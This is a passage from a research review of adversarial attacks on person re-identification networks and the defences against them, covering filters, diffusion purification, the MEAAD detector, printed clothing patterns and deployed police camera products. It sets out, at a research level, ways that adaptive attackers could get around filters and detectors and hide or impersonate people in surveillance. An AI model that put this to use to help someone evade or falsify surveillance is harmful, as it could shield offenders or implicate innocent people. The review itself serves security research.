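| Median smoothing | 78.55 / 91.95 | 0.68 / 0.89 | 3.57 / 4.84 | 3.77 / 6.41 |
| Both | 77.22 / 90.06 | 1.33 / 2.08 | 6.98 / 10.15 | 6.31 / 11.58 |

*mAP / rank-1 accuracy in per cent on Market-1501, with attacks on the query at ε = 8.*

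Together, the filters lower mAP on unaltered images by only 1.3 points, much less than adversarial training does. But under the furthest-negative attack, mAP is only 1.33% with the filters, compared with 31.99% with the dual-invariant defence. The filters help a little more against the self-metric attack, but the right person still comes first in only a tenth of searches.

Reducing colour depth may do so little because rounding removes some of the attacker's changes but enlarges others. Suppose the filter keeps 16 levels, which are 17 apart. If the attacker raises a value from 100 to 105, both round to 102 and the change disappears. But if the attacker raises a value from 108 to 113, the first rounds to 102 and the second to 119, so a change of 5 becomes a change of 17. If the attacker raises many values by 8, about 8 in 17 of them move up a level, so the average change is still 8. The attack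 works by adding up small effects from nearly 100,000 pixel values, and rounding hardly alters the total. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review, also warns that a poorly built filter may enlarge the perturbation.

Median smoothing removes changes that differ from one pixel to the next. If four neighbouring values are all 100, the median stays at 100 when an attacker raises one of them to 108, but rises to 108 when the attacker raises all four. Attacks on re-ID seem to depend mainly on changes that neighbouring pixels share. In *IntensPure*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) divided images into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and described each block by 64 numbers, from coarse to fine detail. Rank-1 accuracy hardly changed when they replaced the 58 finest numbers with those of an attacked image, but fell sharply once they replaced the six coarsest too.

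### Fragile and strong perturbations

Median smoothing did much better in a short follow-up on classifiers by Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*. The Carlini/Wagner attacks search for the smallest change that alters a classifier's prediction. On CIFAR-10 they reduced accuracy to zero, and smoothing with a 2 × 2 window restored it to between 66% and 71%, close to the 73% for smoothed clean images. Xu and colleagues attribute this recovery to the attacks' minimal changes, which leave an image only just across a class boundary, so a slight disturbance can move it back.

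A metric attack has no class boundary at which to stop, so it keeps increasing the distance until it runs out of steps or reaches its perturbation limit. If, for example, it moves a query's embedding by 1.3 and a filter undoes 40% of this, the remaining 0.78 may still be enough to rank other people above the right person. The same filter would defeat an attack that had barely crossed a class boundary.

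The classifier tests also assumed an attacker who ignored the filter. Xu and colleagues left it to further work to study how robust their filters are against adaptive attackers, who design the attack around the defence. The paper with the re-ID comparison doesn't state whether its attacks took the filters into account. If they didn't, an adaptive attacker could probably lower the scores further. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which would stall a simple attack, but the attacker can calculate the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there.

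Bian and colleagues tested their transfer attack, MTGA, against JPEG compression, a randomisation defence and an adversarially trained model. MTGA was not designed to overcome any of these defences, but the mean drop rate across the three was still 59.0%.

### The colour attack and the joint defence

The colour attack of Gong and colleagues pushes the query away from a partly grey copy of itself. It is slightly stronger than the self-metric attack because it draws a new grey rectangle at each step. With a single grey reference for all steps, mAP fell to 11.0% instead of 9.6%, practically the same as under the self-metric attack.

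The joint defence combines a filter with training that alters the embedding model, using recoloured images instead of attacked ones. The training occasionally replaces one or two of a photograph's three colour channels with a greyscale version or a sketch. The sketch is made by inverting the greyscale image, blurring it and blending it with the original greyscale. In other cases, the training converts the whole image to greyscale or recolours only a random rectangle. The network then has to recognise people by their outlines when colour is unreliable.

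The filter shrinks the query to 110 × 50 pixels, enlarges it to 220 × 100, shrinks it again and enlarges it to the network's input size of 256 × 128. Each step mixes neighbouring pixels, which blurs fine adversarial noise but preserves the person's outline.

| Version | Unaltered | Iterated metric | Self-metric | Colour attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 84.7 | 13.0 | 20.0 | 16.1 |
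| Channel mixing | 85.3 | 16.7 | 19.6 | 18.5 |
| All changes in training | 85.6 | 28.7 | 57.1 | 27.6 |
| Training and rescaling | 85.0 | 56.8 | 80.3 | 63.9 |

*mAP in per cent on Market-1501, with ε = 5 and results re-ranked using each image's neighbours.*

Channel mixing alone hardly helps, and rescaling alone raised the ordinary network's mAP under the colour attack from 16.1% to 33.1%. The combination achieves far more than either part. Gong and colleagues argue that this is because a network less dependent on colour forces the attack to target outlines, where rescaling can weaken it.

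The re-ranking step accounts for part of these high scores. Without it, the full defence kept 27.8% mAP under the iterated metric attack, 60.1% under the self-metric attack and 41.1% under the colour attack. On unaltered images, mAP fell only from 72.2% to 70.3%. A network trained on Market-1501 and tested on unaltered Duke images, which come from cameras unfamiliar to it, scored 21.5% with the defence and 18.9% without it.

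The defence also reached 60.7% mAP against mis-ranking attacks crafted on another network, compared with 46.4% for GOAT. Adding the rescaling filter to GOAT raised its mAP to 50.7%.

It is less clear how the defence would fare against an attacker who knows about the rescaling. Standard rescaling is linear, so it can be written as a matrix R. If g is the gradient of the distance with respect to the rescaled image, the gradient with respect to the original pixels is Rᵀg. An attacker can therefore account for the rescaling when computing the gradient and look for changes that survive it. Gong and colleagues argue that varying the sizes at random would still protect the system, but they report no test of this. An attacker could respond by averaging the gradient over many possible sizes.

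### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

A more elaborate filter adds noise to the query to mask the attacker's small changes, then restores a natural-looking image with a diffusion model that has learned what ordinary pictures look like. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) presented DiffPure, a method of this kind for classifiers. The process can erase details that re-ID needs, so it also harms clean queries.

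*IntensPure* adjusts its cleaning to the strength of the attack, ε. It first estimates ε from the search results, partly by checking whether the people retrieved resemble the query and each other, and whether their attributes, such as clothing, match the query's. If the estimate is zero, it leaves the image unchanged. Otherwise it cleans only the six coarsest components of each 8 × 8 block, for longer when the estimate is higher, and limits the change to any pixel value to the estimated ε.

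Lee, Min and Yoo (2024), in *QuEst*, developed another estimator and combined it with several cleaning methods, including DiffPure.

| Protection | Unaltered | Metric attack, ε = 8 | Metric attack, ε = 16 | Mis-ranking, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.84 | 20.86 | 0.00 | 5.70 |
| DiffPure | 74.73 | 51.54 | 38.93 | 13.00 |
| *IntensPure* | 88.36 | 66.65 | 60.42 | 49.52 |
| DiffPure with *QuEst* | 88.51 | 67.83 | 62.21 | 51.45 |

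*Rank-1 accuracy in per cent on Market-1501.*

With a good estimator, the general-purpose DiffPure does slightly better than the method built for re-ID, so most of the benefit seems to come from cleaning the right images by the right amount.

These scores are better than those for adversarial training, but they were measured against weaker attacks. The metric attack at ε = 8 left the unprotected network with 20.86% rank-1 accuracy, while the iterated version in the Zhou comparison left 1.95%. The attacker in *IntensPure* has full knowledge of the re-ID model, but the main experiments include no attack on the estimator or the cleaning step. Speed could also be a problem for live video, since *IntensPure* takes 64 milliseconds per image with a single diffusion step and a full cleaning may need many steps.

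Researchers who work on classifiers do test such cleaning methods against adaptive attackers. The DiffPure study attacked its own defence using gradients computed through the entire cleaning process, and *TARO* (2026) reports that its method withstands adaptive attacks better than earlier ones. The DiffPure study found that diffusion models cannot defend against colour-related corruptions, which is a concern for re-ID because many attacks there mainly disturb colour.

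### Detection by disagreement

An attack that pushes a query away from its true matches usually leaves it in a part of the embedding space where nobody is a good match. The top results then look unlike the query and unlike each other, and networks the attacker didn't target return different people from the targeted one. *Multi-Expert Adversarial Attack Detection in Person Re-identification Using Context Inconsistency* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses these signs in a detector called MEAAD.

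MEAAD runs each query through several re-ID networks, called experts, and collects the top 15 results from each. It then measures

- the cosine similarity between the query and each result,
- the cosine similarity between every pair of results from the same expert,
- the share of the other experts that also retrieved each result.

Four experts together produce 540 numbers (60 + 420 + 60). A small network, trained on clean and attacked queries, uses these numbers to classify the query as clean or altered.

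In MEAAD's main test on Market-1501, the attacker knew one of the four experts but not the other three or the detector. Half the queries were clean and half carried mis-ranking attacks. MEAAD classified 98.5% of them correctly, and 95.3% on Duke. With only the attacked network, it still reached 95.2% on Market-1501, so most of its accuracy does not depend on the extra experts.

Wang and colleagues also trained the detector on one of four classification attacks and tested it on the others, with accuracy between 93.7% and 96.9%. In a later comparison by Lee and colleagues, MEAAD detected MetaAttack, the combined universal attack of Yang and colleagues, with 94.0% accuracy. The estimator in *IntensPure*, used as a detector, reached 95.9% without training on MetaAttack, and *QuEst* reports 98.7% for its own estimator.

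These percentages would mean many false alarms in practice, where attacked queries are presumably rare. If MEAAD misclassified 1.5% of both clean and attacked queries, and one query in 1,000 were attacked, then in 100,000 searches it would catch about 98 of the 100 attacks but also flag about 1,500 clean queries. Only 6% of its alarms would be genuine. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more attacks.

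### When the attacker knows of the detector

MEAAD is the only one of these re-ID defences with published results against attacks designed to evade it. The first such attack adds a term that makes the search results look more consistent. It lowered detection accuracy by 1.3 points when the attacker knew only the target network and by 3.5 points when the attacker knew all the experts.

This is encouraging, but the attack may not have been as strong as possible. The third group of measurements counts shared results, and a count has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Unless the attacker replaces the count with a smooth approximation, the added term can improve only the other two groups.

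The second attack is designed to make all the experts retrieve the same wrong person, so that they agree. It worked for only 211 of 3,368 queries. MEAAD still detected 88.6% of those and missed about 24, or 0.7% of all queries.

A literature search found no detector of altered images built for re-ID in 2025 or 2026, though newer work covers other systems. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) tests its detector on images altered to fool classifiers. *Mind the Gap* (2025) looks for attackers who send a model many slightly different queries to work out how it responds. A re-ID service could use that idea against repeated probing, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who crafts an altered image on a surrogate model and submits it once.

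### Printed patterns

The filters are poorly suited to patterns on clothing. The print that Wang and colleagues designed in 2019 has broad areas of colour and was optimised with random blurring, so smoothing or rescaling would probably leave it largely intact. Reducing colour depth has a similar weakness. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), it works less well against attacks that limit how many pixels change instead of how much each one changes. *IntensPure* can't remove a bold print either, because its estimator was trained on attacks with ε up to 16 and the estimate limits how much it can change each pixel.

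MEAAD detected the 2019 pattern with 99.6% accuracy on Market-1501, but software had pasted the pattern onto the photographs. MEAAD's developers, Wang and colleagues, say this favours the attacker, who controls exactly how the pattern appears. It may also favour the detector, since a pasted pattern lacks the folds and shadows of real cloth. Three older detection methods that the team adapted to re-ID also scored about 99%, including one that looks for unusual relations between neighbouring pixels.

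MEAAD also assumes that the attacker alters the query but not the gallery. If only the gallery images show the pattern, they may rank too low for the detector to examine. The top results would then be strangers, who might look inconsistent enough to raise an alarm. But a search for someone who never passed the cameras would also return only strangers. Every query in the standard Market-1501 test has a correct match in the gallery, so the published detection rates don't show whether MEAAD can tell these two cases apart.

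## Evidence about deployed camera systems

A literature search found no published attack on a re-ID product that police, cities or companies use. All the attacks it found targeted research networks. Vendors may have tested attacks on their products privately, but privacy and legal concerns can deter outside researchers. Bian and colleagues write that such concerns stopped them from testing AP-Attack on a real surveillance system, so they ran a substitute test.

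### Fifty new pedestrians

In one study, researchers collected images of 50 pedestrians, added them to Market-1501 and attacked BOT, a 2019 re-ID network that uses a ResNet-50 trained on Market-1501. The attack lowered mAP from 74.7% to 32.4%, a relative drop of 57%, compared with an average drop of 72% in their benchmark tests on unfamiliar models and data.

The starting score of 74.7% is surprisingly high, given how much accuracy re-ID networks usually lose on new cameras. The new photographs may have been easy to match, or the average may include Market-1501's own 3,368 queries. If it does, the 50 extra people would hardly affect it, and the result would be little more than another benchmark score. The supplement doesn't specify which queries the score covers, or how many images and cameras the test involved.

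Bian and colleagues also measured the speed of their generator. It took 8.9 milliseconds per image (about 112 images per second) on a GTX 1050 Ti, an inexpensive graphics card from 2016, and 90.3 milliseconds (about 11 images per second) on a laptop processor. They conclude that the attack can keep up with surveillance video at 10 to 30 frames per second. But each person in a frame has to be altered separately, so the graphics card could handle three people at once at 30 frames per second, and the processor could handle one person at 10 frames per second. Finding the people and writing the altered crops back into the video would take additional time.

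### Between the camera and the model

AP-Attack is a digital attack, so the attacker needs access to the video on its way to the model or in storage, for example as an employee or an intruder. A passer-by can't use it, however fast the generator is.

Intruders can sometimes watch a camera's feed, which is easier than altering it. Benn Jordan, a data scientist, told the news site 404 Media that he and a colleague had found Flock Safety camera feeds on the internet that they could watch without a username or password. Flock is an American company best known for roadside cameras that read licence plates. An intruder who can alter video could also delete the relevant clip, but an adversarial change leaves the video looking complete to anyone who checks it.

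Some systems also accept video from the public. MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025) describes Track, a search tool from Veritone. Police can upload YouTube videos to it, as well as footage that residents send in from phones or doorbell cameras. Anyone who supplies a clip can alter its pixels before sharing it. Such an attack would affect only that clip and would have to survive video compression. None of the attack studies tested this kind of attack.

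Attackers may be able to gain full knowledge of a camera system's software. Cox (2026) reported in *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* that hackers took down a Flock camera from above a road and copied nearly all the data inside. The files revealed in new detail how the cameras track vehicles and people. A vendor should therefore assume that outsiders can eventually obtain any neural network that runs inside a camera on a pole. Matching across cameras needs images from many places, so the matching software may well run on a server, where it is harder to steal.

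### What police and cities use

Veritone's Track is among the best-documented products. According to MIT Technology Review, it had 400 customers in 2025, including state and local police departments and universities, and federal prosecutors had begun using it in August 2024. Investigators can search for people by body size, gender, hair, clothing, shoes and accessories, and Track can assemble a timeline of one person's movements across locations and video feeds. At that time it worked only on recorded video, but the company's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, expected a version for live video within a year.

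Veritone advertises that Track can single out a person without face recognition or personally identifiable information. According to StateScoop, Track relies on attributes including height and distinguishing clothing or marks. Biometric Update mentions "spatial and visual cues".

Part of the demand comes from restrictions on face recognition. At least a dozen US states limit its use (Marketplace, 2025), and The Marshall Project (2025) described tools like Track as a way for police departments to get around such rules. The laws often refer to biometric data, which generally means fixed characteristics such as faces, gait and fingerprints, not clothing. Vendors therefore have a reason to rely on clothing and other features that people can most easily change.

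Flock's customers search for people in a similar way. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found at least hundreds of searches by description, such as "person on skateboard". Flock told Crimmins (2026, *How do you solve a problem like Flock?*) that such searches use visible elements, such as shirt colour or glasses, and "not a biometric template". The searches work on images from the company's other cameras, not its licence-plate readers. Crimmins adds that Axon and Motorola sell technology that does the same or similar things.

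Cisco's product is closer to the re-ID task in research papers. The product sheet, *Cross-Camera Tracking*, describes picking out a person of interest and then searching other cameras by "full-body characteristics", even when the face isn't clearly visible. The system sorts hours of footage into clips for a human team. Many police forces have such teams. KQED's *Flock Is Catching Flak* (2026) reports that hundreds of US police departments run real-time crime centres, which bring together video and other data. Many of these centres now use AI software such as Axon's Fusus.

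### More evidence than one picture

Nearly all the attack studies compare single pictures by appearance alone, while a deployed system may have much more to go on.

A camera recording 10 frames per second yields 50 cropped images of someone who takes five seconds to walk past. A system can compare all of them with the query and keep the best match, so a worn pattern has to fool the network in every frame. If the pattern had an independent 74% chance of doing so in each frame, roughly the rate in the 2019 trial of printed patterns, it would succeed in all of ten frames only 5% of the time. The true figure would be higher, because neighbouring frames look almost the same and their results are not independent. But a person who walks through the whole view is also seen at many distances and angles, and the pattern is likely to work poorly at some of them.

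A system can also average the embeddings of n frames. Suppose each altered embedding has length one and a cosine of s with the person's true embedding. If the rest of each embedding points in an unrelated direction in every frame, these parts mostly cancel, and the cosine of the average with the true embedding is about

s / √(s² + (1 − s²)/n).

With s = 0.3 and 20 frames, the cosine rises from 0.3 to 0.81, and the attack has probably failed. If the attack moves every frame in the same direction, the changes don't cancel out and the cosine stays at 0.3. An attacker with access to the video can do this, for instance by pulling all the frames towards the same stranger. Using multiple frames is therefore a better defence against adversarial clothing than against someone who edits the stream. In the most similar physical test, PapMOT's printed patches confused a video tracker only at short range,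 but the tracker followed people within one video instead of matching them across cameras.

Time and place can narrow a search, because a person who leaves one camera's view can reach the next only within a certain period. If the next camera recorded 20 people in that period, an attack that makes the ranking random still leaves the right person first in 5% of searches and among the first ten in half of them. A stronger attack could put the person last, but an officer can easily look through all 20. A low rank is much more damaging in the huge gallery of the standard Market-1501 test. Time and place help less when police search a whole city over several days. They also make impersonation harder, because a match is implausible if the person being impersonated was across town a minute earlier.

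**Clothing attributes.** Operators can also search by describing a person's clothing. If an attack changes the embedding but leaves the jacket recognisably red, a search for red jackets still finds the wearer. AP-Attack tries to prevent this by disrupting five attributes at once, and digital attacks on text search have reduced the search's accuracy to almost zero. A printed pattern is unusual and easy to describe, so an operator who has seen one clip of the wearer could search for the pattern itself. The published physical trials didn't test this.

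A pattern on a shirt leaves the face uncovered. Flock's Condor cameras can turn to follow people and automatically zoom in on their faces, according to a 404 Media report quoted in Schneier's *Flock Exposes Its AI-Enabled Surveillance Cameras*. Claudel and colleagues cite printed eyeglass frames that evaded face recognition in up to 97% of attempts. Their own impersonation patch reduced the accuracy of the face network FaceNet from 98% to 76% and of a ResNet-50 from 92% to 47%. They attacked each network separately, though, and someone subject to both face recognition and re-identification would have to defeat both at once.

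Police may choose not to use face recognition even when they have it. New police cameras in Dallas come with face recognition, but the department doesn't plan to use it (Wood, 2026, *Dallas police expand AI camera presence, say they won't use facial recognition*).

*AI security cameras may soon recognize your walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes a system that identifies people by their gait when their faces are blurred, hidden or too small. A print on a shirt doesn't change the wearer's stride or outline, so it should have little effect on a gait system that works from outlines, though this prediction isn't based on a test. The product descriptions above don't mention gait, and vendors have a reason to leave it out because it is legally a biometric.

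Veritone calls its Track software a "culling tool", meant to find the important parts of a video faster. An officer who watches the selected clips can reject a stranger the software ranked first, but can't notice a clip the software left out. Human review should therefore protect better against impersonation than against evasion. None of the attack studies measured how often officers catch either kind of attack.

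Experience with face recognition suggests caution. Many police departments bar officers from arresting someone solely because of a face match, but many officers do so anyway, according to a Washington Post investigation cited by Fortune (2025).

### The networks in papers and in products

Attack studies rely on a small set of mostly old research networks. Bai and colleagues attacked five architectures, the newest from 2018, with rank-1 accuracies between 84.3% and 93.2% on Market-1501. The 2025 supplement by Bian and colleagues illustrates their attack on four networks, from 2016, 2018, 2019 and 2021. Even the 2026 study supported by Bedfordshire Police tested attacks on research networks, not a police product.

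The vendors' descriptions don't name the networks they use. According to Queen Mary University of London, Veritone bought the technology behind its tracker in 2022 from Vision Semantics, a spin-off company that Professor Sean Gong founded. Gong also co-authored the paper on HACNN, one of the five architectures that Bai and colleagues attacked. The tracker and HACNN therefore have related origins, but Veritone may have replaced the technology since.

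Products may use larger and newer networks than those tested in the papers, but a company that processes thousands of hours of video has a reason to choose a small, fast one. Some products may not compare embeddings at all. A search for "orange vest" can use a classifier that labels clothing, which metric attacks aren't designed to fool.

A newer network probably gives little protection by itself, since attacks that used full knowledge of the target network defeated large networks as thoroughly as small ones. Training data is likely to matter more. A vendor can train on footage from many customers and places, which makes its network less like any surrogate an outsider could build from public datasets. In the benchmarks, transfer attacks lost much of their strength when the target's training data was unfamiliar.

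### A security threat or protection from tracking

As Bai and colleagues recognised, the same attack can serve criminals or protect people from tracking.

The first reading is that the attacks are a security problem. Wang and colleagues, who made the 2019 printed patterns, warn that a criminal could easily escape a re-ID search by deceiving the model. Steelberg told MIT Technology Review that several ongoing court cases include video evidence from Track, so mistakes in such a system could affect trials as well as searches. An ordinary suspect has simpler options, such as taking off a jacket, which weakens this reading. Someone with access to the files is a more serious threat, because they could hide an accomplice without leaving a gap in the footage.

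In the second reading, the attack is a defence against dangerous tracking. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) calls Veritone's Track "a potentially authoritarian technology". Federal immigration agents had detained activists after the activists appeared at pro-Palestinian protests, and Veritone's customers include the department that employs those agents. Some of the Flock searches that 404 Media reviewed mentioned a person's race or signs of political affiliation. Researchers have also designed attacks to protect people from tracking. Claudel and colleagues cite *Attack is the Best Defense* (2022), which describes a way to alter a person's image so that it matches nobody in the gallery.

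People who want to avoid re-identification rarely control the camera or its files. They can alter the photographs and videos they publish, which may help if police later load these into a search tool. In the street they can only wear an adversarial pattern, and the evidence for that comes from two small trials. A pattern that fails can make its wearer easier to follow, so a protester who relies on one could be worse off than with no protection. The case for using these attacks to protect privacy therefore needs stronger evidence than a demonstration that they sometimes work.

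The two readings also lead to different views of defences. If a vendor makes its network more robust, it becomes more reliable both for police looking for a violent suspect and for an agency following a protester. Whether that is an improvement depends on who is allowed to search and why, and changing the network cannot settle that.

### Harm to the person impersonated

Impersonation can cast suspicion on someone else in two ways. Suppose a burglar's altered image matches a neighbour. If police search with the burglar's picture, the neighbour's clips come up first, and officers may treat the neighbour as the suspect. If police are already following the neighbour, the burglar's clips may enter the neighbour's timeline and make it look as if the neighbour was at the scene. The second error may be harder to spot because most of the timeline is correct.

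An officer could compare the faces in the clips, but this check is weakest when faces are hidden or too blurred to recognise, which is when appearance-based search is particularly useful. False matches in face recognition have led police to arrest innocent people, according to Marketplace. Most US police departments don't have to report their use of face recognition, and few keep records of it, according to Fortune. If they treat appearance matching the same way, a wrongly suspected person may never learn that software suggested the match, and so wouldn't know to ask for the original image and have an expert examine it.

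Evasion can harm bystanders too. A search that fails to find the right person still ranks someone first, unless the system applies a threshold and returns no match. Someone who evades a search only to protect their privacy may therefore direct attention to a stranger, especially if the attack moves the image's features closer to another person's.

Impersonation doesn't always require an adversarial pattern. Nathan Wessler, an ACLU attorney, gives the example of someone who often wears the same boots, coat and backpack in winter, so that "their profile is going to be the same day after day". Anyone who buys a similar outfit could come close to that profile, deliberately or by accident. A vendor who tests only for adversarial changes would miss this simpler way to implicate another person.
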